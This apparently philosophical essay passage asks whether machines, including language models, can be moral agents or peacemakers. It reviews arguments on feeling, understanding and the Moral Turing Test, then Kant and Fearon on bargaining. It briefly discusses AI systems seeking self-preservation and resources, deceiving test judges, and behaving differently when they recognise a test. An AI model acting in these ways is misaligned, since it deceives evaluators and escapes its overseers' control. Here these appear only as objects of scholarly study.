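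The other objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Purves and colleagues compare such a weapon to a racist who enlists in a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnic group. He obeys the laws of war and shoots only legitimate targets, but most of us would be uneasy about sending him because his motive is terrible. They argue that a machine cannot act for the right reasons either. According to Semler, they think moral judgement has a felt quality, which a machine without consciousness would lack.

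The racist soldier deserves no credit for his restraint. Purves and colleagues go further and argue that an autonomous weapon's lack of right reasons counts against using it at all. Theirs is therefore one of the few arguments here that bear on whether an act is right, although the act is the commander's. The comparison with the soldier doesn't quite support their conclusion. He may disturb us because of his hatred, which the weapon lacks. And if he were the only marksman who could free a village without hitting the villagers, it would be hard to justify not sending him. Lacking the right reasons may matter somewhat, but it can't matter very much when lives are at stake. The argument may also apply too widely. Purves and colleagues concede that any sound objection to autonomous weapons may also count against unarmed autonomous machines, although they hope that theirs doesn't.

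Some people also act well without being able to say why. Suppose a man has driven aid lorries through the mountains for thirty years and always stops in winter for people on foot. When a new colleague asks him why, he says, "You just stop." He doesn't deliberate, and he would do badly on the parts of Hills's list that call for explanations. Yet most people would rather rely on him than on the politician who wants a peace prize, and would give him more credit. If acting for the right reasons required being able to state them, he would not be acting for the right reasons.

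The natural answer is that the driver acts for reasons he can't state. He drives past a man selling cigarettes but brakes for a man lying in the snow, so his habit responds to need. This is a good answer, but it might also let a machine's conduct count as moral action, if that conduct responded to need just as precisely. Anyone who thinks only the driver acts morally has to say what the driver has that the machine lacks, and the obvious suggestion is that he cares whether people freeze.

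### Feeling

Véliz argues that only a being that feels can care. She adapts the philosophers' zombie to ethics, imagining "moral zombies" that give to charity, betray their friends and stand up for the weak just as people do, but feel nothing. She denies that they could be moral agents. On her account, a moral reason must matter to the agent who acts on it, and nothing matters to a being without feelings. Its "values" are at most a list of items with numerical weights. A robot that offers to carry a woman's groceries treats her aching arms only as an instruction, since it has no wish to relieve her and no idea what aching arms feel like. Véliz doesn't require an agent to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can still want to ease a woman's labour pains, because he knows what pain is.

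According to Semler, the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno makes the narrower claim that one must have experienced moral emotions to understand that something is morally wrong. A being that enjoyed sunshine and disliked cold but had never felt anything like guilt would meet Véliz's minimum requirement but not Rodogno's.

Both arguments bear on credit and answerability. Véliz points out that locking a robot in a cell would be only a show of punishment, because the robot doesn't value its freedom. She also makes a claim about reliability, that nothing without sentience will ever identify moral problems and respond to them adequately, so she thinks Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are really one class. Her zombies can't support this claim, since by definition they respond as well as we do. She has to rely on the argument about stand-ins and on examples of existing software, some of which are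 out of date. In 2021 she wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. People now argue with language models every day, and the models often change their answers. The models may not appreciate the reasons, but her contrast between persuading people and programming machines is now less clear.

Psychopaths seem to provide some evidence about what happens when feelings are missing. They can be highly intelligent, and they know what other people consider wrong, but they show no genuine remorse or apparent sympathy for the people they hurt. Véliz follows the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and so are not full moral agents. If so, general intelligence and knowledge of the rules are not enough to make people act well.

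But psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so they are not examples of beings without sentience. Véliz replies that she takes sentience to be necessary for moral agency, not sufficient. Guilt and compassion may be necessary too, and a being that feels nothing can't have them. She also cites research in which psychopaths who tolerated more pain tended to be more callous. The correlation is suggestive but can't show that reduced sensitivity to pain causes callousness, and even very callous psychopaths are far from feeling nothing.

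Researchers also disagree about how much psychopaths understand. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopaths in British secure hospitals, unlike other patients, failed to distinguish moral wrongs such as hitting someone from breaches of convention such as talking in class. They tended to treat both as seriously wrong, perhaps because they wanted to seem reformed. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave American prisoners a similar task but told them in advance how many of the acts counted as moral wrongs, so that they would gain nothing by condemning everything. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they distinguished the two.

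If Blair's result is right, people who lack moral emotions may also lack moral understanding, as Rodogno's view would predict. If the later result is right, psychopaths can tell what is wrong but don't care. That would still suggest that reliable conduct requires feeling, but it would count against the claim that understanding does. Both studies recruited people in custody, so they can't show how many unfeeling people stay out of trouble.

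This evidence is even harder to apply to machines. A psychopath who defrauds a widow wants her money and has no guilt to hold him back, whereas a machine without feelings has no greed to restrain. It can still have goals, though. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicted that advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources because this would help them achieve their goals. Véliz objects that Omohundro's word for such a tendency, "drive", is misleading because the machine feels no urge. That may be so, but the machine would be no less dangerous to anyone who stood between it and those resources. A machine with goals needs something to restrain it, as guilt restrains most people, but the evidence about psychopaths doesn't show that only guilt can do this.

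In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Ethics*, Novelli uses psychopathy differently, as a test case for inferring feelings from behaviour. If psychopaths' lack of feeling shows in their behaviour, then behaviour that never shows such a lack is some evidence of feeling. This is awkward for Véliz, because the better a machine behaved, the more reason we would have to suspect that it wasn't a zombie. But the inference is weaker for a language model than for a person, because the model learned from text written by people who have feelings and could reproduce the signs of guilt without feeling guilty.

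Neither argument rules out every possible machine. Véliz allows that robots may one day have desires and values of their own, but says these would come from sentience, which may require a body, rather than from computing power. Rodogno limits his conclusion to today's robots. He adds that if robots ever had the right emotions, they would be so like us that deciding to make them would be almost as serious as deciding to bring human beings into the world.

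### A life behind the words

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Zack, a utilitarian philosopher, has spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he has often put his own family first. Adam doesn't know what to do, so he consults a phone app whose makers trained it on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, and which gives the advice a panel of experts would give. He follows its advice and sleeps soundly.

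Sparrow expects most readers to find Adam shallow. Nobody would think this of Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, or of Charles, who lets a mechanic diagnose his car. Anyone could solve those problems for them, but nobody else can solve Adam's dilemma for him. If he regrets the outcome, he will feel remorse for his own decision, not for the app's reasoning. Sparrow takes this idea from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who called it "the personal in ethics".

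The value of moral advice likewise depends on who gives it. Two people can use exactly the same words about letting a father die, though only one of them has something to say. The difference lies in how each has lived and how seriously each speaks, which we judge partly from their faces and voices. The same remark can be profound from a moral exemplar and banal on a tea towel. Machines have no lives that could give their words weight, and no faces that could show whether they meant them. Sparrow infers that we could never tell a wise machine from a foolish one, so neither word applies to machines. He also thinks that a machine's decisions are not decisions *for* the machine, because we can't make sense of the idea of it feeling remorse.

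This is mainly an argument about answerability. It would still apply if the app had given Adam the right answer, and even if it did so every time. Sparrow denies that anyone can calculate how reliable a moral adviser is, but this is hard to reconcile with his view that moral questions have right and wrong answers. An adviser who kept recommending that the army leave its wounded behind would have a bad record, whatever sort of life she had led.

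Adam is shallow because he fails to think, and he would be just as shallow if he had telephoned his uncle and done what he was told. Sparrow would agree that nobody escapes responsibility by taking advice. But the uncle may have sat at his own father's bedside, and then he could tell Adam what it is like to live with either decision. An app could only repeat what other people have said about it.

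It is hard to judge how much this matters. Suppose a woman in Adam's position reads an unsigned letter from an archive, in which someone tells a friend how he decided to let his father die. She knows nothing about the writer's life or what he looked like, but as she reads she realizes that she has been keeping her own father alive for her own sake. If she then learned that a language model had generated the letter, she would probably feel cheated, which suggests that she had been relying on the writer having lived through what he described. She would still be right about why she had kept her father alive.

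Sparrow says that ethical reasoning will remain human "for the foreseeable future" and admits that he struggles to imagine this ever changing. A machine would need a life that guilt could ruin and forgiveness could change, and he suspects it would then be unclear whether it was a machine at all. This argument comes closer than the others to excluding every possible machine, but partly because Sparrow declines to call anything with such a life a machine.

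### Reflection

Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, argued in 2024 that today's machines are not moral agents. For her, a moral agent must be able to deliberate, reflect on its reasons and the likely results of its acts, and act accordingly. Small children cannot do all this, so being human is not enough. It isn't necessary either, because most states qualify, as do companies and charities with the right structure. Such a body has an identity beyond that of its members and lasts as they come and go. Its procedures can commit it to a policy that some or all of its members opposed, and it can later review its reasons for the policy. Looser groups such as the G7 don't qualify because they have no such procedures. States have no feelings or consciousness of their own, so Erskine concludes that a moral agent needs neither, and she doesn't base her case against machines on their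 lack of feelings.

Machines fall short in a different way. The Phalanx, a naval weapon, can find, track and fire on a target without human help, but Erskine considers this autonomy only in a very weak sense. In her view, a moral agent needs "reflexive" autonomy. A machine would have to be able to evaluate and revise the code its makers gave it, so that it could choose to do otherwise for reasons of its own. She thinks no existing machine can do this, and she takes no position on whether one ever could.

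An agent needs reflexive autonomy to be answerable for its actions, since it would make no sense to blame something that could only carry out other people's plans. But reflexive autonomy doesn't guarantee reliability, because an agent that can revise its principles can revise the good ones. Erskine thinks it is almost incoherent to want weapons that are fully autonomous and also certain to obey the ethics of war. People who need a dependable monitor for a ceasefire line might prefer a machine that can't reconsider its instructions.

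Writing a program that changes its own code is not very difficult, so most of the difficulty lies in the words "of its own". Behdadi and Munthe quote the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who holds that computers will always be products of human behaviour and human decisions, however independently they come to act. If that disqualified them, no machine could be a moral agent. But states are also products of human decisions, and people wrote their constitutions. Anyone who accepts Erskine's view of states can't exclude machines merely because people made them.

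Those who think consciousness is necessary can question what Erskine says about states. Semler notes that a corporation isn't conscious but has members who are, and the same is true of a state. When a foreign ministry reviews why a truce collapsed, its officials are the ones who read the reports and wince. Erskine can answer that the ministry may adopt a conclusion none of them favoured. Even so, the officials did all the thinking that went into it. Suppose the ministry replaced them with programs, one at a time, and kept its procedures for reviewing decisions. On Himma's view, once the last official had left, nothing would remain that anyone could sensibly blame. Erskine's conditions concern what an organisation can do, so they don't clearly imply that anything important would have changed.

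## The case that competence is enough

Someone who thinks moral competence is enough can agree with critics that a language model has never felt remorse and that there is no point in shaming it. She will still ask why the people living along the river should care, if the model keeps drawing sensible ceasefire lines. She has a harder time saying what competence consists of. The least demanding accounts consider only what a machine says and does, while others also consider how it arrives at its decisions. The most demanding account discussed here, Semler's, requires a machine to understand moral reasons but not to feel anything.

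### The Moral Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted it to ethics in 2000 as the Moral Turing Test. In an interview with the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), Allen said he had started from the technical question of whether a computer could calculate what Kant's or Bentham's theory requires. But people disagree about which theory is right, so a machine that followed one perfectly would still fail by the standards of anyone who preferred another. The Moral Turing Test avoids this problem. Interrogators talk to the person and the machine about moral questions only, and if they can't pick out the machine more often than by guessing, the machine counts as a moral agent by this standard.

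Whether a machine passes depends partly on how many guesses the interrogators make. Suppose they can spot a certain machine 60 per cent of the time. With only twenty guesses, they would need at least fifteen right to rule out luck at the usual 5 per cent level. They would manage that only about one time in eight, so the machine would usually pass because the test was too short.

A test of conversation also favours good talkers, so Allen and his co-authors described a version based on conduct. The interrogator reads paired descriptions of actual, morally significant actions by a person and a machine, with all clues to their identity removed. But she might recognise the machine because it consistently behaves better than people do, and it would be odd to fail it for that. In the last version, the comparative Moral Turing Test, she says whether one of the two acted less morally. The machine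 passes if she doesn't rate its conduct below the human's.

How much this proves depends on which human the model is compared with. Doing no worse than the politician who wants a peace prize proves little. Overall ratings can also hide rare disasters. A model might handle thirty-nine disputes more fairly than the experienced mediator, then recommend starving a town in the fortieth, which she would never do.

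In 2016 Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued that imitation is the wrong basis for such a test. A system could pass by deceiving the judges or by reasoning badly to answers that look good, and it could merely match people when it could do better. They preferred verification, in which designers build systems with inspectable reasoning and show that this reasoning reliably predicts what the system will do. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, add that the test measures how well an agent talks about morality, whereas morality is mainly about how one acts. This criticism applies somewhat less to versions that use descriptions of conduct, though someone still has to choose which acts to describe. Verification would be better evidence of how a machine will behave, but it is difficult with a language model because nobody wrote the patterns it relies on.

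### Floridi and Sanders

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a different standard in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They held that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to consider. At a given level, an agent must have three properties:

- interactivity: it and its environment can act on each other;
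- autonomy: it can change its own state without an outside event causing the change;
- adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

A machine that Donald Michie built in the early 1960s shows why the level of description matters. It played noughts and crosses using about three hundred matchboxes, one for each position it might face, filled with coloured beads that stood for moves. An operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position and made that move. After a win he added beads of the colours he had drawn, and after a loss he took some away, so the machine gradually improved. Someone watching a single game sees a player with fixed habits, someone watching a whole tournament sees a player that seems to learn, and someone who can see the beads sees only a man following a simple procedure.

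For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. The agent is good if it stays within some threshold and bad if it crosses that threshold. For example, a program might send ambulances across a ceasefire line and adjust its routes as it learns about delays. Its threshold might be that no wounded person waits more than an hour. Floridi and Sanders call this "mind-less morality" and distinguish accountability from responsibility. The program can be accountable for harm because it is the source, even though it has no intentions and so isn't responsible. People can still censure it by modifying it, disconnecting it from the network or deleting it without a backup.

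Critics object that this changes the subject, and Semler calls such definitions highly revisionary. By this standard, a spam filter that learns from its users and loses an invitation to peace talks is a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders can reply that their standard lets us identify the source of a harm without first finding a guilty person. This is useful when hundreds of people built the system and none of them intended the result. But people who claim that only humans can make peace don't deny that a program can do harm. Accountability in Floridi and Sanders's sense is also much weaker than answerability, since an agent can have it without being able to give or grasp a reason.

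### Block's machine

The Moral Turing Test and the three criteria both judge a machine from the outside. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that shows what is wrong with this. Its programmers choose a length of conversation, such as an hour. They list every possible typed conversation up to that length, a very long but finite list, and keep only those in which one side's replies all make sense. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When she answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

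The machine never says anything foolish, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers.

Now suppose the programmers keep only conversations in which the machine's side talks like the experienced mediator. The machine would tell an interrogator that the wounded should cross the river first, explain why, and seem to work out that a besieged town needs its insulin before the talks end. It would pass the original Moral Turing Test and appear to have every ability on Hills's list without ever considering a case, because the programmers considered them all in advance and the machine only retrieves the results.

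Nobody could build this machine. If there are a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, thirty turns allow 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's example still works, because he was asking what intelligence consists of, and for that question an impossible machine is as good as a real one. But since no real machine could store so much, one that passes a long and varied test must be doing something more than looking up whole conversations. A defender of the behavioural view can therefore say that good behaviour can be evidence of moral competence, even if it isn't the same thing.

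Functional accounts escape Block's objection because they require inner states with the right causes and effects. Suppose the mediator believes that the wounded will die if they wait. She uses this belief to plan the convoy, to object to a delay and to choose which doctors to call. If she learns that a field hospital has opened on the near bank, she revises all three decisions. No single state of Block's machine guides all three. Its answers about the convoy and the doctors are separate entries, and they are consistent only because the programmers made them so. A functionalist can therefore deny that the machine is competent without mentioning feelings.

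This doesn't answer Searle. The man in his example could use water pipes to reproduce all the causal relations in a brain, and a functionalist has to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese, which many people find hard to believe.

### Functional morality

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen compared machines by their autonomy and their sensitivity to moral considerations. A gun with a childproof safety catch has almost none of either, and any values it reflects are its designer's. Wallach and Allen called this operational morality. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy but little moral sensitivity, although designers can keep it from banking too steeply for passengers' comfort. Software that helps doctors with ethical dilemmas is more morally sensitive but doesn't act on its own. Functional morality covers a wide range of machines that can themselves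 assess and respond to moral considerations but fall short of full moral agency.

Wallach and Allen were mainly concerned with what engineers could build before anyone settled what full moral agency requires, so despite its name, this isn't quite a functional account of the kind that answers Block. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) wrote that machines capable of following moral principles, let alone understanding them, still seemed remote, and he doubted that computers would soon surpass human intelligence.

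Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, divide moral competence into five elements: a system of norms, a vocabulary for representing them, and the abilities to judge, decide and communicate in light of them. This division makes it easier to say what is wrong with a particular machine. A robot ceasefire monitor, for example, might apply the rules well but be unable to explain to a colonel why it reported his patrol. None of the five elements obviously requires feeling, but someone who thinks moral judgement does require it could accept the list and still deny that any robot can satisfy it.

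### Semler on agency without feeling

Semler imagines philosophers helping engineers to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. She argues that the robot could still have four capacities that demanding accounts of moral agency require.

**Action.** On the standard theory, an agent acts intentionally when beliefs, desires and intentions cause what it does in the right way. Semler argues that these states need not be felt. A woman packing her passport for Zurich uses her belief that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it is like to have that belief. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. Some philosophers define desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be something other than the desire.

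But the people in these examples are all conscious and could bring the belief or desire to mind if asked. Searle later argued that an unconscious state is a mental state only if it could in principle become conscious. If he was right, the robot would have no beliefs at all, and the rest of the argument would fail. Semler's stronger point is that the leading theories define belief by what it represents, by its causes and effects, or by the behaviour it explains. None of these definitions requires feeling, though Searle would reject all three.

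Toddlers can act, but they aren't moral agents because they don't have concepts such as moral wrongness. For Semler, having a concept means roughly being able to use it accurately and appropriately, which takes more than simple usage. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that dogs are scary and cats are cute, and someone with moral concepts should be able to distinguish moral rules from conventions.

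Pain is a harder case, since a robot that had never felt it would lack part of the concept. But Semler says that nobody has the whole of any concept, and that the robot could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and how pain changes what people do. She says this would be enough for it to work out its obligations. Rodogno compares moral wrongness with the colour red. A blind woman with a device that identifies light frequencies can make most of the inferences sighted people make about red, but he thinks she can't grasp its connection with moods. Semler answers that the woman can learn which colours calm people, and even why, and that it is implausible to say she has no concept of red.

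An agent that responds to moral reasons has to notice morally relevant facts, treat them as reasons, and decide differently when they change. In one of Semler's examples, Aleks can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would not. He must notice the bystander and also count the injury as a reason against the quick route. Someone dividing money between two people should be able to change her mind if she learns that one of them has stolen from the other.

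People often rely on feelings to do this, and Véliz thinks an agent must feel the pull of a reason. Semler thinks Véliz mistakes what is usual for what is necessary. The robot might recognise pain from its neural signs or because someone reported it, and all that matters is that it gets the information. Feelings can also mislead people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they don't get frightened or frustrated. If nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules, Semler says, that is a difficulty for programmers and has nothing to do with consciousness.

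**Moral understanding.** An agent could have the first three capacities and still not understand what it was doing, as Semler suggests of the man in a moral version of the Chinese Room. She therefore keeps understanding as a separate requirement and defines it using Hills's list of abilities. She argues that these are all abilities to reason and to apply concepts to new cases, and that none requires feeling. She agrees with many critics of machines that an agent must grasp why its act is right, and disagrees with them only about whether this requires feeling.

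Some philosophers think understanding also requires empathy. Elisa Aaltola distinguishes representing another person's feelings from sharing them. According to the research she relies on, psychopaths are good at representing feelings but bad at sharing them, while the reverse is true of autistic people. She concludes that moral agency depends on sharing feelings. But according to Semler, psychopaths may be moral agents who understand morality and behave badly anyway, or they may respond poorly to reasons because they have trouble governing themselves in general.

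Véliz requires less than Aaltola does, only that a moral agent have some experience of pleasure and pain. Semler doubts that this small amount of experience is what gives people their understanding. A woman who has only been sad in ordinary ways can't work out from her own sadness what depression is like, and a depressed friend might resent her for trying. Nobody can imagine what suffering is like for an octopus either, but many people understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

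The octopus example is less convincing than it looks. We can't imagine an octopus's pain, but we may understand why it matters because we know what it is for something to hurt. The robot might be more like Eleanor, who knows that eating meat is wrong only because her friend told her. It could say that the wounded should go first because they are in pain, but if someone asked why pain is bad, it could only report what people say. But most people couldn't add much to "it hurts", and Hills doesn't require anyone to keep explaining forever. By her list, the robot could understand why the wounded should go first even if it had to take it on trust that pain is bad. Semler admits that this part of her case is speculative, because no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness.

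Even an agent with all four capacities might not be motivated to do anything. A robot might know that a town needs insulin but have no desire for the town to get it. Semler replies that most philosophers reject the idea that people act only for their own pleasure. If people can do some things simply because they are right, pleasure isn't the only possible motive. The robot could want other people to be well off, and it might have fewer selfish desires than we do because satisfying them would give it no pleasure. She accepts that something other than feeling would have to motivate it, but doesn't say how anyone could build that.

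Some readers will think this robot is a moral agent only in a diluted sense. Semler asks them to explain why it doesn't really have the four capacities, or to name another capacity that moral agency requires and that depends on consciousness. She describes a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong and offers the victim compensation. She sees no reason to excuse it just because it doesn't know what harm feels like. Himma would say that blaming it is pointless if it can't feel shame. Semler's answer, in effect, is that an agent can deserve praise or blame even when some ways of expressing that praise or blame make no sense. Praising the robot to make it happy would be silly, but the robot could still be praiseworthy. She concedes that this won't persuade anyone who holds that responsibility is essentially a matter of emotions.

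Semler doesn't claim that any existing machine is a moral agent. She says cash dispensers and simple chatbots are not, and she expects the four capacities to be hard to build.

### Groups without feelings of their own

On Erskine's view, states are already moral agents without feelings of their own. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that some groups make judgements that aren't simply those of their members. Suppose a truce commission has to decide whether an army must compensate a village. The army must pay if it fired the shells and knew that civilians were there, and not otherwise. The three commissioners disagree:

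| | Did the army fire? | Did it know? | Must it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each commissioner is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for payment and rejects the payment. The commission can avoid this by voting only on whether each condition is met and drawing the conclusion from the results. It will then order the army to pay, although two of its three members think the army shouldn't. List and Pettit think a group that manages its judgements this way can be a responsible agent. It must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes. They don't require the group to have feelings of its own.

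But the commissioners have feelings. Anna may have visited the village, and Clara may have lain awake over the evidence about the guns. Semler raised this difficulty about corporations, and her own argument doesn't rely on groups. The commission is a good example of a group reaching a judgement that most of its members don't share, but it can't show that anything would understand the case if no people were involved.

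### Artificial persons

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) draws on political philosophy to reach a conclusion similar to Semler's. John Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share despite their disagreements about religion and the mind. He held that, for questions of justice, someone is a full and equal member of society if she has two "moral powers". The first is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, a view of what makes one's own life worthwhile. The paper argues that an AI system could have both powers without being sentient.

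Understanding and applying principles of justice seem to be cognitive abilities. Acting *from* them is more difficult, because Rawls, like Kant, distinguishes this from merely conforming to them. Rawls worried about citizens who keep the peace only while it suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar infer that he needed citizens to be reliable rather than to have any particular feeling. A citizen acts from justice if she would still be just when injustice would benefit her. They suggest testing this in a machine by simulating votes in which it is sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, though they acknowledge it might recognise the test and behave differently. Nobody can run such experiments on a human citizen, and Kant thought people could never be certain even of their own motives.

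But reliability doesn't seem to be enough. The paper mentions mechanisms that might make a machine's commitment robust, including software that blocks forbidden actions. A soldier whose rifle locks whenever he points it at a civilian will never shoot one, whatever he stands to gain, but he isn't acting from a sense of justice. It would be different if he held his fire because he saw that the man in front of him was a farmer. A functional account can distinguish these cases because it considers which inner state produced the restraint. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do suggest examining a model's internal workings to find out whether the principles of justice are guiding its decisions, which would be better evidence than its record alone.

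A critic might say that a machine can't have a conception of its own good because nothing is good or bad for it, just as it isn't good for a spreadsheet to show a profit. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer with the example of an artist who cares about her work but not about her own happiness. Rawls would accept that she has a conception of the good. A machine might similarly aim to advance science or help the needy, and its existence would go better or worse depending on whether it succeeded.

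The comparison with the artist is weaker than it looks, because she could have been happy and chose not to care about it. Part of the answer depends on Rawls's rule that a shared conception of the person must not rest on controversial doctrines. Anyone who rejects the rule can insist that feeling matters even though people disagree about what it is. But if Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, a machine could have something to lose without being able to suffer, and so might be a party to a peace agreement and not just a mediator. They don't think any current system has the two powers. They expect that designers would have to build them in deliberately, and that a machine would have to persist over time to have them, unlike a copy of a model that runs for a few minutes.

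### Asking about roles

Behdadi and Munthe suggest dropping the question of whether machines are moral agents rather than waiting for philosophers to agree on it. They would ask instead how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume the participants are moral agents. The delegations at the river could then discuss whether a model should draft clauses, monitor the line, or sign on someone's behalf, without first deciding whether it has beliefs.

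This is sensible advice for the delegations, but the older questions remain because different roles require different things. A monitor has to be reliable, and the villagers may not care whether it deserves credit, but a commander who apologises for the shelling has to mean it. Semler makes the related point that anyone who wants to keep robot judges from passing sentence has to explain what consciousness contributes to sentencing, not just say that the robots lack it.

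## Whether peace can be made without moral motives

If peace requires moral motives, a machine that lacks them cannot make it, however well it drafts agreements. Kant gave his honest merchant no moral credit, but he thought that people could at least begin to make peace out of self-interest. In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he considers the complaint that only a nation of angels could live as a republic, because human beings are too selfish. He replies that the problem of organising a state can be solved "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent".

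### Kant's devils

Kant's task is to design a constitution for a society of devils. Each devil is willing to rob his neighbours but wants a police force to stop them from robbing him, and each hopes to be the one exception to the law. The constitution must make these selfish aims check one another, so that the devils behave in public as if they had no such aims. A devil can then be a good citizen without being a morally good person.

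Kant requires intelligence here, but not a moral motive. His word is *Verstand*, often translated as "understanding", but it is not moral understanding in Hills's sense. A devil has to foresee what would happen if nobody obeyed the law, but he doesn't have to see why robbery is wrong. The passage therefore counts against only some of the critics who deny that machines can make peace. Anyone who says that a language model can't make peace because it has no conscience has to explain why it needs one when the devils don't. The passage doesn't affect Searle's objection, because the devils know what their laws mean.

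The devils also have a common government, unlike two armies facing each other across a river. Kant relied mainly on trade to keep peace between states. He argued that war ruins commerce, so governments that need money will try to prevent it "without any moral urge". Kleingeld (2006) explains in *Kant's Theory of Peace* that Kant regarded a peace based on self-interest as fragile and thought that a perpetual one would need moral dispositions to support it. But he expected these to develop under the fragile peace, as states spent less on weapons and more on education, and as people came to see as right what they had first accepted as prudent.

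But self-interest doesn't always favour peace. Kleingeld points out that the citizens of a powerful state may calculate that they would gain by attacking a weaker one. A devil would make the same calculation, so the argument needs an account of when a deal serves self-interest better than war.

### When both sides prefer a deal

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account, now called the bargaining model of war. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each. Side A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost A 10 and B 15. A can then expect 50 from war (0.6 × 100 − 10), and B can expect 25 (0.4 × 100 − 15). A will accept any share above 50, and B will accept any share above 25, which leaves less than 75 for A. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 50 and 75 to fighting.

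In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs of fighting, all as fractions of the territory's value, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the total cost of the war, which the two sides save by not fighting. Both can prefer a division within this range to war without pitying anyone or thinking the division fair.

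This assumes that the sides can divide what they are fighting over and that they don't enjoy gambling. Fearon thought that states could usually divide things if they wanted to, by adding money or concessions on other issues, or by taking turns. Mafia dons are closer to Kant's devils than most real bargainers are, and Fearon notes that they have apparently avoided wars among themselves by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. He also treats each state as a single agent and sets aside the problem of leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer for it.

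The puzzle is then why wars happen at all. One answer is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance at 0.85 and B puts A's chance at 0.5:

| | Both put A's chance at 0.6 | A says 0.85, B says 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Least A will accept | 50 | 75 |
| Most B will let A have | 75 | 65 |
| Deals both prefer to war | 50 to 75 | None |

With these costs, the sides can still make a deal if their estimates differ by less than 0.25. Here they differ by 0.35.

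Two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate of their chances in a war, so Fearon attributes disagreements about those chances to information that governments keep secret. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese knew more about both armies. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese minister who boasted about his troops, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

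An honest government would be in the same position, because a dishonest one would make the same announcement. Honesty helps only if the other side can recognise it. A go-between who could inspect both sides' secret files might tell them that a deal existed without revealing why. That job would require accuracy and discretion more than good motives. Fearon, however, knew of no clear case in which leaders concluded from an enemy's tough bargaining that their own side was less likely to win, and he suspected that the limits of leaders' reasoning might explain more disagreements about who would win than secret information does.

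### Promises that stop paying

Two sides can agree about everything and still fight. Suppose the territory yields 100 a year for five years, and a war in the first year would decide who holds it for all five. With the original chances and costs, A can expect 290 from war and B can expect 185. If they split each year's yield sixty-forty, A gets 300 and B gets 200, so both do better than they would by fighting.

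But suppose A is arming, and from the second year its chance of winning will be 0.9. B could then expect only 25 from a war over the remaining four years (0.1 × 400 − 15), so A could take everything else without making it worthwhile for B to fight. Even if A gave B all of the first year's yield, B would end up with 125, less than the 185 it can expect from attacking now. B attacks because it fears not an invasion but the peace it would have to accept later, as Fearon says of such cases.

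An advantage to striking first can cause a similar problem. In the original one-year dispute, suppose A's chance is 0.75 if it strikes first but only 0.45 if it waits for B to strike. A will hold its fire only if it gets at least 65, and B only if A gets no more than 60. Both would still prefer some division to war, but neither can trust the other to stick to it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than duel but, without a sheriff, would each shoot the other in the back.

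These are called commitment problems, and a moral motive would help with them. If A kept its promises out of duty, and B knew this, the sixty-forty split would hold even after A grew stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns feared he would use the advantage to demand more. Fearon believes both sides wanted to avoid the war that followed. A Soviet leader known for keeping promises even when breaking them would have benefited him might have got the islands.

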